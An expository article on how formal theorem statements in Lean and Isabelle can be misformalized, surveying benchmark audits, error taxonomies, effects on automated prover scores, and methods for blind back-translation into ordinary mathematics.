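# Catching misformalized theorem statements by translating them back into ordinary mathematics

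## Why a checked proof can establish the wrong theorem

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Its user writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and the program checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language, which is called formalization, was slow manual work until recently. The mathematician Thomas Hales (2026) recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI systems now do much of this work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its system had generated a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of code, in 11 days.

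Nobody needs to read 13 million lines that a proof assistant has checked, but somebody does need to read the theorem's statement. The proof assistant checks that the proof establishes the formal statement in the file. If that statement makes a different claim from the one its author intended, it is a *misformalization*, and even a flawless proof of it establishes the wrong theorem. One way to catch a misformalization is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary mathematical prose and compare the result with the original problem.

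### What the kernel certifies

Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Most Lean work uses Mathlib, a shared library that Hales puts at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, from more than 700 contributors. Human experts review contributions to Mathlib, so a statement that uses only its definitions at least builds on trustworthy ones. The other relevant system is Isabelle, whose most widely used version, Isabelle/HOL, works in higher-order logic. Isabelle users have built their own large collection, the Archive of Formal Proofs.

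Lean users mostly prove theorems with *tactics*, commands that fill in routine steps or search for a proof. Tactics are complicated programs, and some have bugs. These bugs do limited harm because every tactic has to produce a complete proof in Lean's core logic, and a small separate program, the *kernel*, checks that proof and does nothing else, as the Lean Language Reference explains. Isabelle has a similar protection. *The Isabelle Framework*, by Wenzel, Paulson and Nipkow, describes a design in which a theorem is a value of a protected data type that code can create only through the basic inference rules.

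The kernel's acceptance means that a particular formal statement follows from particular definitions and axioms. A user still has to check which axioms. Lean's placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and the editor's check marks can appear beside a theorem that relies on a lemma containing `sorry`. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends printing the list of axioms, where any `sorry` shows up. It also warns that these checks do not show whether the statement is the intended one.

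Kernels can also have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed one that let a malicious program pass off a "proof" of any theorem, according to the release notes in Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). Running several independently written kernels on the same proof helps guard against such bugs, but it doesn't help against a misformalization, because every kernel would correctly accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

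### Statement and proof

Here is a small theorem from Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*:

```lean
theorem sqrt_mul_le_half_add (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
    √(a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

The brackets introduce two real numbers, a and b, and two hypotheses, that neither is negative. The conclusion, after the colon, is that the geometric mean is at most the arithmetic mean. Everything before `:=` is the statement, and everything after it is the proof, which is missing here. A reviewer who wants to know what the theorem states can skip the proof, however long it is. Learning to read statements also takes far less time than learning to write proofs.

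*AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) lists four things that a formalized theorem and proof should get right. Lean certifies that the code type-checks and that the proof has no gaps. A judge must assess whether the formal theorem states exactly the original theorem and whether the formal proof follows the original proof. Type-checking is weak evidence about the theorem's meaning. On ShadowBench, a set of research-level theorems, the best agent's statements compiled 61.8% of the time but matched the original only 11.2% of the time.

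Whether a formal proof follows the written proof is a separate question from whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and the two are easy to confuse. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof it accompanied. Such a mismatch is a problem for someone who wants the written argument validated, but if the goal is only to know whether the theorem is true, any proof the checker accepts is enough, provided that the formal statement is faithful.

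### Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a neat example of an unfaithful one in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lightly rewritten, and with Mathlib already imported, it runs:

```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Here `def` names a proposition (`Prop`), so this time the text after `:=` is the claim itself, and the code contains no proof. The symbol ∀ means "for all", → means "implies", and ℕ is Lean's type of natural numbers. The code compiles, which shows only that the expression is well formed.

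In Lean, the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and all n > 2 is false, although it looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and setting a = b = c = 0 and n = 3 gives 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

No proof of this statement can compile, but a short proof of its negation would, and the file would then contain a certified disproof of something named `FermatsLastTheorem`. The definition would do more damage as a hypothesis. Anything follows from a false assumption, so for every X, Lean would accept a proof of "if `FermatsLastTheorem`, then X".

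Now put the claim into words and set it beside the original:

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Original problem | There are no positive integers a, b, c and n, with n ≥ 3, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. |
| Formal statement, in prose | For all natural numbers a, b, c and n (0 included), if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. |

The original theorem has "positive" where the translation has "0 included". A reader who notices the mismatch will try zero and find the counterexample in seconds. Adding the hypotheses 0 < a, 0 < b and 0 < c fixes the formal statement. If the translation had left out the parenthesis and stopped at "for all natural numbers", the many mathematicians who start the natural numbers at 1 would have read it as a correct statement of the theorem.

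Buzzard expects any mathematician competent in Lean to spot this error by reading the code. Other statements are much harder to read. When the Xena post was written, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture depended on over 10,000 lines of definitions that were not yet in Mathlib.

### The ways a statement can go wrong

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) sets out a scoring rubric for a model judge, a language model that decides whether two statements make the same claim. The judge gets a textbook statement and a prose version of its Lean counterpart, and checks whether each implies the other. If both implications hold, the Lean statement is faithful. If only the Lean version implies the textbook's, it is stronger and still passes. If the Lean version does not imply the textbook's, it fails, with one exception.

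Buzzard's statement is too strong. It covers every case of the real theorem and adds the cases with zeros, which are false. Read literally, the rubric would accept it as a strengthening. That leniency is safe once the kernel has accepted a proof, since a false statement cannot be proved. It is not safe for a benchmark, a set of formal problems on which developers test automated provers, because those statements have not yet been proved. False statements in a benchmark lower the scores and make the provers look weaker than they are.

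A statement that is too weak has the opposite effect, giving provers credit for easier problems than the ones they appear to have solved. It is also more dangerous for an announced result, because the proof exists and passes every check. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a weak version of the Goldbach conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean is a *totalized operation*, which means that it is defined for all inputs by convention, so 2 − 3 = 0. Karazoupis replaced the exact equation with a truncated difference, and the primes 3 and 3 then satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 up, including 20. The result passed six kernel checks. In the extreme case, a weak statement has no content. Among Lean statements that a language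 model had produced from another formal library, Jana and colleagues found 70 whose conclusion was literally `True`, and a model judge approved 10 of them.

A *vacuous* statement is true only because its hypotheses can never all hold. For example, a theorem about every natural number n with n < 0 is true whatever it concludes, and one reversed inequality is enough to produce it. On a benchmark, a prover gets credit for such a theorem without proving the intended one. Announced as a result, the theorem has no content, but the proof checker accepts its proof like any other.

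Finally, the formal statement may be of a different theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Buzzard estimates that in around 38 of the 290 cases with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who sees a paper and a Lean file side by side could easily assume that it does.

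### Translating the statement back

Comparing an English sentence with a block of code takes someone who reads both fluently. Back-translation splits the job into two steps. First, the reviewer or a model *informalizes* the formal statement, that is, translates it into natural-language mathematics. The result is called a *rendering*. The second step is to compare the rendering with the *source statement*, the problem as its author originally wrote it, so that both texts are in the same language.

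In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) also require that whoever writes the rendering not see the source statement. A model that has just read a request to sort a list will tend to repeat that request when it describes the code, whereas a *blind rendering* can draw only on the code. The method has already been used on research mathematics. For *Relative formalization in Isabelle/HOL of a result in inverse problems* (2026), AI agents without access to the manuscript translated the main definitions and theorem statements back into English twice. The reasoning was that an error would go unnoticed only if mistakes in the two directions cancelled out, which should be unlikely. That holds if the mistakes are independent, but a model that consistently starts the natural numbers at 1 could write Buzzard's faulty statement and then render it as a claim about positive integers.

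The idea that translating formal statements into English is easier than the reverse goes back to *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022). Wu, Jiang and colleagues had Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, translate 38 expert-picked Isabelle theorems, lemmas and definitions into English, and judged 29 of the translations (76%) more or less correct. From English into Isabelle, Codex translated 38 of 150 competition problems (25%) perfectly.

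Those two percentages are not really comparable, because the samples differ and the graders of the English assumed a reader who would supply obvious context and correct obvious slips. They counted as minor an error that put two points in the same connected component of the plane, where the context called for the complement of a curve. As written, that hypothesis is trivial. Such a slip may be tolerable in training data, which is what Wu and colleagues had in mind, but a reviewer needs to see that kind of detail. A better-matched comparison shows a gap in the same direction. Jiang, Li and Jamnik (2023), in *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization*, cite a test by Azerbayev and colleagues on 371 university-level problems, where Codex informalized 62.3% correctly and formalized 13.4%. Current models are far better than Codex, so these figures still indicate the direction of the gap but not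 its size.

Jana and colleagues offer a structural reason for the gap. A formal statement contains every hypothesis, type and quantifier, so the translator only has to put into words what is already there. Ordinary mathematics leaves some of these out. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that two roots of x² − 3x + 2 = 0, x₁ and x₂, sum to 3. Any reader assumes the roots are different, 1 and 2, but a translator into Lean or Isabelle must work out that the formal version needs the condition x₁ ≠ x₂.

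A translation back into ordinary mathematics is evidence of what a formal statement means, but it can be wrong. The statement's meaning depends on the definitions it uses, which may be in other files, and a translation may get them wrong. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4 took the Isabelle type `eint` to be the integers with both infinities added, whereas the theory that defines it adds only positive infinity. Ranta (2026), in *Symbolic Informalization*, prefers rule-based translation because language models can also hallucinate when translating formal statements into ordinary mathematics.

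### Scoring a reviewer

A reviewer can fail by missing a misformalized statement or by flagging a faithful one. *Defect recall* is the share of misformalized statements that the reviewer flags, and *faithful recall* is the share of faithful statements that the reviewer accepts. *Macro recall*, the main score that Amster and colleagues report, is the average of the two.

Suppose that a batch of 100 statements contains 20 misformalizations, and compare three invented reviewers:

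| Reviewer | Flags, of 20 misformalized | Accepts, of 80 faithful | Defect recall | Faithful recall | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each statement | 15 | 72 | 75% | 90% | 82.5% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 80 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Flags everything | 20 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

A reviewer who accepts every statement without reading it judges 80 out of 100 correctly, but has a macro recall of 50%, the same as a reviewer who flags every statement.

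Macro recall does not, however, reflect how common the errors are. The reviewer who reads each statement raises 23 flags in this batch, 15 of them correct. If the same reviewer read 1,000 statements, only 40 of them misformalized, the same two recalls would produce 30 correct flags and 96 false alarms.

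## How often benchmark and competition statements are wrong

People have found many errors in the best-known benchmarks by comparing the formal statements with their sources, even though experts wrote many of these statements and developers have tested provers on them for years. In the most careful audits of Lean statements, between 14% and roughly 40% were faulty, depending heavily on what the auditor counted as an error.

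### Two counts for one benchmark

miniF2F is a set of 488 problems, half for testing and half for validation, from textbooks and from contests such as the American AMC and AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Each problem comes in English and in a formal language. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked every English and Lean statement by hand. They found discrepancies between the two in more than half of the problems, and they corrected over 300 Lean statements.

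Most of the faulty statements were true theorems that were easier to prove than the contest problem. Ospanov and colleagues classify 88 statements as simplified and another 81, whose goals had changed a great deal, as excessively simplified. Another 16 were unprovable as written. If these groups do not overlap, they total 185 statements, or 38% of the benchmark, close to the paper's estimate that about 40% of the formal statements contained an error. The 300 corrections presumably include milder mismatches, such as an English question whose answer appears only in the Lean version.

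Small errors made some statements unprovable. One statement was missing a pair of parentheses around the body of a product. Another used Mathlib's real power function for a cube root, but that function does not return the usual real cube root of a negative number. The auditors formally proved that this statement is false.

*Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports only about 15 errors in the same benchmark. Its edition covers the 244 test problems, so the error rate is about 6%. The annotators all had more than a year of Lean experience and started from error reports that others had published, and two of them worked independently on each problem. The paper also reports about 20 errors, or 13%, in FIMO, a set of 149 problems from IMO shortlists.

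The gap between 6% and 40% seems to reflect different definitions of an error more than different levels of diligence. Liu and colleagues separately rewrote theorems that give away the answer and did not count them among the 15. Ospanov and colleagues count a formal statement as faulty if it is much easier than the contest problem. An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these conventions it follows.

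### Defects typical of competition problems

Contest problems are usually questions with an answer to find, such as a number, a set or a maximum, but a theorem has to be a statement. The easy way to formalize such a question is to write the answer into the goal, so that "What is the value of this expression?" becomes "This expression equals 2". Nearly 200 of the 244 test problems in miniF2F are questions of this kind. A contestant has to find the answer, which is the hard part in many problems, but the prover is given it.

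Whether a Lean statement that includes the answer counts as a misformalization depends on which source it is compared with. miniF2F's English text often ends with a sentence such as "Show that it is 2", which was not in the original contest problem. The Lean statement may be faithful to that text and still be much easier than the problem contestants saw.

A related defect affects problems that ask for all solutions. Here is an invented example:

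```lean
theorem one_direction (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = x) :
    x = 0 ∨ x = 1 := by
  sorry

theorem both_directions (x : ℝ) :
    x ^ 2 = x ↔ x = 0 ∨ x = 1 := by
  sorry
```

The symbol ∨ means "or", and ↔ means "if and only if". The theorem `one_direction` states only that every solution is on the list, so it would remain true if the list also contained 5. The theorem `both_directions` also states that everything on the list is a solution, which the question "Find all real x with x² = x" requires. Liu and colleagues found this defect in miniF2F's version of a 1962 IMO problem, which asks for all real numbers that satisfy an inequality. The Lean theorem states that every solution lies in a certain interval, but not that every number in the interval is a solution.

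Formal versions of problems about a largest or smallest value can lose half of the content by stating only the bound and not that it is reached. A problem from the 2000 AMC asks for the maximum of an expression in three nonnegative integers that sum to 12. The Lean version in miniF2F states only that the expression is at most 112, which would also be true if the maximum were 100.

Sometimes the formal statement omits part of the problem. A 1983 IMO problem asks solvers to prove an inequality and determine when equality holds, but miniF2F includes only the inequality. Ospanov and colleagues note this omission, as does *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026).

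AMC problems are multiple choice with five options, but miniF2F's formal statements leave out the options and assert the right answer. Ospanov and colleagues released two corrected versions. One stays close to the original format, and the other restores the contest format, so the prover has to show that the value is one of the five options without being told which. The restored options can also be wrong. For a 2021 problem about logarithms, the contest's options include 0, 1 and log₂ 5, but the corrected Lean statement lists 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The theorem is still provable because the right answer, 2, is on both lists.

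Another repair is to leave a blank for the answer, which the prover must fill in before proving the theorem. This keeps the statement from revealing the answer but creates a loophole, since Lean accepts any answer that makes the theorem provable. A prover asked for all x that satisfy an inequality could answer "the set of all x that satisfy the inequality". Liu and colleagues often saw provers copy a problem's conditions in this way, and had to exclude such proofs by hand.

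### Textbook exercises and larger collections

ProofNet has 371 exercises in undergraduate mathematics. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) inspected two published Lean 4 versions, both almost direct conversions of the older Lean 3 code. They found formalization mistakes in 118 entries, or 31.8%, and released a corrected version called ProofNet#. The error rate is close to miniF2F's, even though all the ProofNet exercises ask for proofs and so have no answers to give away.

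Checking by hand is slow, and some collections are much larger, such as FormalMATH, which has 5,560 problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for warning signs, such as a division where nothing guarantees that the divisor is nonzero. They ran them on 13 released variants of five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench (100 combinatorics problems) and ProverBench (325 problems, mostly from textbooks and tutorials). The programs produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 have a mechanical proof of the fault, such as a counterexample to the theorem.

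Dividing the 4,833 findings by the 10,318 statements in the 13 variants would not give an error rate, because the variants overlap and one statement can produce several findings. miniF2F appears seven times, and two of those versions differ only in packaging. Most findings are only warnings that the program failed to show that a divisor is nonzero, and the divisor may never be zero. When the researchers labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand, 42 were real problems and 13 were false alarms. The programs also cannot detect a well-behaved statement of the wrong theorem, so a benchmark with no findings may still contain many errors.

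The 398 proven faults are also mixed. Half of them, 199, appear to be cases where a ProverBench file declares an *axiom*, a claim that Lean accepts without proof. This is serious because a prover may be able to solve the problem by citing the axiom, but it is not necessarily a mistranslation. Counterexamples account for 79, of which 55 are in the full FormalMATH set.

Some of the proven faults are in benchmarks that other researchers had already corrected. The programs found one in ProofNet# and eight in each of the two corrected versions of miniF2F, including three counterexamples in each. The counterexamples conflict with Ospanov and colleagues' claim to have a formal proof of every theorem in their corrected versions, because a theorem with a valid proof has no counterexample. The files may have changed between the two studies, or one of the checks may be wrong. Either way, a benchmark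 labeled "corrected" is still worth reviewing.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also propose a taxonomy that, among translation faults, distinguishes *specification errors*, which leave something out, from *formalization errors*, which misstate something. They treat wrong types, wrong definitions and pitfalls in Lean's arithmetic separately. The taxonomy also covers faults outside the translation: test software that accepts an invalid proof, and statements that stop compiling or change meaning as Lean and Mathlib develop.

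A formal statement that drops part of the question is weaker than the original and therefore easier to prove, but one that drops a hypothesis is stronger and may be false, as in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues' main example of a missing hypothesis is an exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V. The exercise asks for a subspace that meets the kernel of T only in 0 and whose image under T is the whole range of T. ProofNet's Lean version does not require V to be finite-dimensional. The theorem holds without this hypothesis, though Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it is needed. By the axiom of choice, which Mathlib uses freely, the kernel has a complement in any vector space, and that complement is the subspace the exercise asks for. The Lean statement is therefore a true generalization of the textbook's, and an audit that counts every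 missing hypothesis as an error will count some harmless ones.

### Research problems

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a growing collection of 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open problems. For an open problem nobody has a proof that could expose a mistake in the statement. The collection's maintainers classify misformalizations by where the fault began, on three levels with six types. They have fixed 291 cases so far:

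| Level | Type | What went wrong | Cases fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: the source is accurate and explicit | Syntactic | The formalizer misjudged how Lean parses an expression, for example by omitting brackets | 9 (3%) |
| | Semantic | The formalizer overlooked how Lean treats a type or operation, for example that the natural numbers include 0 | 103 (35%) |
| | Misrepresentation | The formalizer used a wrong quantifier or connective, or left out a hypothesis that the source states | 140 (48%) |
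| Underspecified: the source is accurate but lacks detail | Implicit convention | The source relies on a convention that experts know and the text omits | 23 (8%) |
| Source: the text is not what its author intended | Reporting | The wording changed as people repeated the problem, usually through typos | 15 (5%) |
| | Mathematical | The source contains a genuine mathematical error | 1 (0.3%) |

Of the 291 cases, 252 are errors at the translation level, where the source statement is right but the Lean statement differs from it. A careful comparison of the two can in principle find these errors. In the other 39 cases, the source statement itself is incomplete or wrong, so the two statements may agree perfectly.

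The 291 cases are errors that somebody found and fixed, so they do not give an error rate. They may also be an unrepresentative sample of errors. The maintainers regularly run automated provers on the collection, and when a prover settles a supposedly open problem, the cause is usually a misformalization. This method is better at catching errors that make a statement easy to prove or disprove, so errors that leave the problem just as hard are more likely to go undetected.

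A better estimate comes from a fixed set of 100 statements, which the maintainers drew at random from the collection, excluding open problems. After releasing the set, they checked all 100 statements, partly by hand and partly with language models, and found 14 unfaithful. Seven of these differ slightly from the source but are valid problems that are at least as hard. Four are unprovable, and three are weaker than the source. The maintainers call 14% a lower bound on the error rate.

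The error rate is probably higher for mathematical problems in the usual sense, because 43 of the 100 statements are simple test lemmas or basic facts about definitions. The statements had all passed review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics, as every contribution to the collection must.

Erdős Problem 978 shows that a defect can begin in the source. Almost half of the collection's statements come from a website that catalogues the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Problem 978 is about a polynomial f of degree k with integer coefficients. The original question was whether, for infinitely many n, f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free, meaning that no prime's (k − 2)th power divides it.

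Taken literally, the question sometimes has an uninteresting answer. If k is 3, then no prime at all may divide f(n), so f(n) has to be 1 or −1, and that happens for only finitely many n. For k = 5, consider

f(n) = n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4) + 8.

The product of five consecutive integers is always divisible by 8, so 2³ divides f(n) for every n, and f(n) is never 3-power-free.

Several attempts to formalize the problem showed that it needed more hypotheses, and the website's maintainer revised it. The new version requires that k be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that for every prime p there be some n for which p to the power k − 2 does not divide f(n). This last condition rules out the example above. A word-for-word Lean translation of the original question would still have been a misformalization, because entries in *Formal Conjectures* are meant to match the statement that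 the author intended.

### Isabelle

All five audits examined Lean statements. miniF2F and PutnamBench, a set of problems from the undergraduate Putnam competition, also have Isabelle versions, but none of the audits gives an error rate for those.

Some of the Lean findings do apply to other formal languages. Ospanov and colleagues point out that their corrections to miniF2F's English text help everyone who uses the benchmark, whatever the formal language. If the English omits a condition, an Isabelle statement based on it will probably omit it too. Like Lean, Isabelle/HOL truncates subtraction of natural numbers and gives 0 for division by zero.

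Other conventions differ between proof assistants. The square root of −4, for example, is 0 in Lean's Mathlib and −2 in Isabelle/HOL. Copying a formula symbol by symbol from one system to the other can therefore change its meaning, so the same statement may be correct in one and faulty in the other.

The best-known early figure for Isabelle comes from Wu and colleagues, who found that Codex translated 25% of competition problems perfectly. That figure measures the raw output of an early model, so it is weak evidence of how often expert-written benchmark statements are wrong or how accurate current models are.

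### What the errors do to prover scores

To measure how much unprovable statements lower scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements with proven faults from four benchmarks and corrected them by hand. Both provers they tested solved none of the original statements, since these were unprovable. After the correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. The faults lowered the scores by far fewer than 20 problems because most of the corrected statements were still too hard for these provers.

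miniF2F also contains statements that are too easy and raise the scores, and the results of Ospanov and colleagues make it possible to separate the two effects. These are the scores of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the test half, before correction and on the corrected version that keeps the original format:

| Fault in the original | Statements | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 | 5 |
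| Simplified | 40 | 36 | 29 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 37 | 27 |
| All test problems | 244 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

After the corrections, the prover solved 5 problems it had missed before and missed 17 it had solved before. The net loss is only about five percentage points, although 98 of the 244 statements had one of these faults. The provers in these two experiments are small models from 2025, and stronger provers would lose less on the harder versions.

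Because of the 13 unprovable statements, no system can legitimately score above 94.7% on the original test set. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the best systems now routinely solve more than 99% of miniF2F, so they must have used a version with at least some of those statements repaired. Ammanamanchi and colleagues complain that papers often do not specify the version, which makes their scores hard to compare.

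Liu and colleagues report that Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 215 of the 244 test problems when the theorems contained the answers, and 57 when it had to fill in blanks. They attribute most of the drop to the prover's lack of training on theorems with blanks. GPT-OSS-120B, a general-purpose language model, found the right answer to every problem that asked for one. When it wrote its answers into the theorems for Goedel-Prover-V2 to prove, the two models together solved 201. For a prover that can get this kind of help, the benefit of the leaked answers is therefore closer to 14 problems, the difference between 215 and 201.

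Ospanov and colleagues also measured how errors accumulate when a system starts from the English problem. One model translated each problem into Lean, and human experts kept the first translation that compiled and was faithful to the English. A second model tried to prove it. The researchers then compared the resulting theorem with the original problem and gave no credit if the theorem was excessively simplified.

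Earlier papers had reported 97% accuracy for translation and about 70% for proving, so one would expect a combined accuracy of around 68%. The paper's main result for the original miniF2F is a combined accuracy of about 36%. With the strongest prover in the experiment, it was 49.2% on the test half.

One reason for the shortfall is that the 97% came from an automated judge. This judge, which used back-translation, passed 97.5% of the test translations by a system called Herald, whereas human experts accepted 62.7%. The comparison is not quite fair, because Herald made up to 128 attempts at each problem and the experts graded only the first one that compiled. When Herald had just one attempt, the judge accepted 49.6% and the experts accepted 55.3%.

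The other reason is the simplified theorems. If excessively simplified theorems had earned full credit, the strongest prover would have scored 77.5% instead of 49.2%. On the corrected version in the original format, the corresponding scores were 74.2% and 69.7%, so correcting the statements reduced the gap from 28.3 percentage points to 4.5.

The errors make less difference in the fixed set of 100 statements from *Formal Conjectures*. The four unprovable statements limit the score to 96%, and the three weakened ones could add at most three points, while the best system in the paper solved 68%. A single weak statement matters much more when it formalizes an open problem, because a prover could prove it without solving the problem itself. The collection's maintainers therefore inspect every proof of a formalized open problem by hand.

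## Producing an informal rendering of a formal statement

A rendering helps a reviewer only if everything in it comes from the formal statement. Much of the work therefore lies in deciding what the translator, usually a language model, gets to see. Here is an invented file in the style of many benchmarks:

```lean
abbrev largest_product_answer : ℕ := 25

/-- The largest value of x(10 - x) for an integer x is 25. -/
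theorem largest_product :
    IsGreatest {y : ℕ | ∃ x : ℕ, y = x * (10 - x)}
      largest_product_answer := by
  sorry
```

`IsGreatest S a` means that a belongs to the set S and that no element of S is larger. The text between `/--` and `-/` is a docstring, a comment that documents the theorem. The translator should receive only this:

```lean
theorem target :
    IsGreatest {y : ℕ | ∃ x : ℕ, y = x * (10 - x)} 25
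```

### Preparing the code

The first step is to remove the proof, which is often much longer than the statement and can reveal what the author was trying to prove. Amster and colleagues, who also work with program specifications, similarly remove the body of each program, because a model could infer the intent from it without reading the specification.

Cutting the text at the first `:=` usually works, but a statement can contain `:=` if it introduces a local abbreviation with `let`. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, had to handle this case for two of the 621 statements they prepared from six research projects. In a definition such as Buzzard's `FermatsLastTheorem`, the text after `:=` is the claim, so it has to stay.

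The next step is to remove comments and docstrings. The docstring above has "integer" where the code has natural numbers, and a translator that reads it may copy the wrong word. Mei and Douglas are formalizing a reference work on special functions. The docstring in their sample theorem contains the source's equation, but they give their translator the code without comments. Comments on any accompanying definitions should be removed too.

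Names can reveal the intended theorem as much as comments can. A model given the name `FermatsLastTheorem` may produce the familiar version from its training data, with positive integers, even if the code differs. A neutral name such as `target` avoids this with no drawback, and hypotheses can be renamed `h1` and `h2`. Library names have to stay because the statement can't be interpreted without them.

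A name can easily reach the model by accident. An early version of Amster and colleagues' software gave the models each test case's identifier, and some identifiers ended in labels such as `control__true_and`, which recorded how the researchers had altered the statement. The researchers removed the labels and reran the tests. The translator in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* still receives each declaration's name.

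If the file stores a problem's answer separately from the theorem statement, the answer has to go back into the statement before translation. PutnamBench, for example, keeps answers in constants like `largest_product_answer`. Without that constant's value, 25, a translator could write only that some unspecified number is the largest value, and a reviewer could not notice a wrong answer. Amster and colleagues substitute the answers first for this reason.

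Finally, the translator needs enough context to interpret the statement. Lean authors can use `variable` to declare variables and hypotheses once for a series of theorems, and Isabelle authors can put shared assumptions in a *locale*. A reviewer who copies only the theorem's own lines will lose these assumptions. In Lean, `#check @target` prints the full statement, including any hypotheses from `variable` lines.

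The definitions that a formal statement uses are often in other files. For 310 of their 621 research statements, Mei and Douglas had to supply definitions that did not appear earlier in the same file. They give the translator every definition the statement uses, although the rendering need not spell out all of them.

Whoever compares the two texts needs context from the source, but the translator should not see it. For example, a textbook may state at the start of a chapter that all functions are continuous. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* passes the surrounding textbook prose only to the judge, and Mei and Douglas give their judge a separate list of constraints from earlier in the source.

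### Keeping the source from the translator

The translator should not see the original informal statement, because a translator who has seen it tends to repeat it. Telling a model to ignore the original is unreliable, because the model may not follow the instruction. Amster and colleagues use a separate model call for the translation, and in their tests the judge missed more defects when the translator had seen the original.

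The source can also reach the translator in less obvious ways. An AI agent with access to the project's files can open the paper or the problem list. A model that wrote the formal statement earlier in the same conversation still has the original in its context. A model should therefore translate in a new session with access to only the prepared text. A human translator should be a colleague who has not read the problem.

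A model's memory is harder to control, because the model may recognize a famous theorem or competition problem from the code alone. Unfamiliar variable names might make this less likely, but no preparation can rule it out, so a reviewer of a well-known result should expect the model to have a rough memory of the intended theorem.

It also helps to have unrelated models write and judge the renderings, because they are less likely to miss the same errors. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* uses DeepSeek V4 Pro to write the renderings and gpt-oss-120b, from another developer, to judge them. Mei and Douglas pair Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.5. For the same reason, the translator should not be the model that wrote the formal statement.

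### Literal prose and textbook prose

Published prompts call for different kinds of English. The prompt in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* instructs the translator to write the statement as it would appear in a textbook, to "State the mathematics, NOT the Lean syntax", and not to drop or add hypotheses. Jana and colleagues also ask for textbook-style prose, with the definitions written into the text.

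Other prompts instruct the model to list the parts of the statement. In *JURY-RL* (2026), these are its "variables, types, conditions, quantifiers, constraints, the final claim". That prompt is written for a judge that sees both the source and the code, but a translator that sees only the code could use the same list. *FormalTCS* (2026) has a similar instruction for stating theorems in English: "quantify every object, name every hypothesis explicitly".

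The prepared statement above could come out in either style:

| Style | Rendering |
|---|---|
| Literal | Let S be the set of natural numbers y such that y = x · (10 − x) for some natural number x. The natural numbers include 0, and 10 − x is 0 whenever x is greater than 10. Then 25 is in S, and no element of S is greater than 25. |
| Textbook | The largest value of x(10 − x) for a natural number x is 25. |

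The textbook version is much easier to compare with the original problem, but it leaves out that 0 is included and that the subtraction is truncated. The omissions are harmless here because the largest value is 25 under any of these readings. They would matter if the problem asked for the smallest value, because the Lean expression has a minimum of 0, whereas x(10 − x) has no minimum over the integers.

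Textbook prose can easily omit the types of variables. *ITPEval* (2026), a benchmark for translation between proof assistants, includes a logarithm problem from miniF2F. In the English version, x, y and z "all exceed 1" and w is positive, but the kind of number is not specified. The benchmark's Lean statement uses natural numbers, but a model that translated the English into Lean chose real numbers. When the researchers translated the model's version into English and back, the real numbers remained and nothing looked wrong. *ITPEval* describes the real-number version as weaker, but it is stronger because it also covers the natural numbers. A reader of the English could not tell which Lean version it came from.

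Literal prose is long, and a reader may lose track of the claim among a dozen hypotheses. The reader also has to recognize familiar concepts from their definitions. For example, a hypothesis that begins "for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for all x and y" and continues in the usual way is uniform continuity. If "for all x" comes before "there is a δ", it is only ordinary continuity. A textbook rendering would use one of the two names, and the translator might choose the wrong one. A literal rendering keeps the quantifiers in order, but the reader has to notice the difference.

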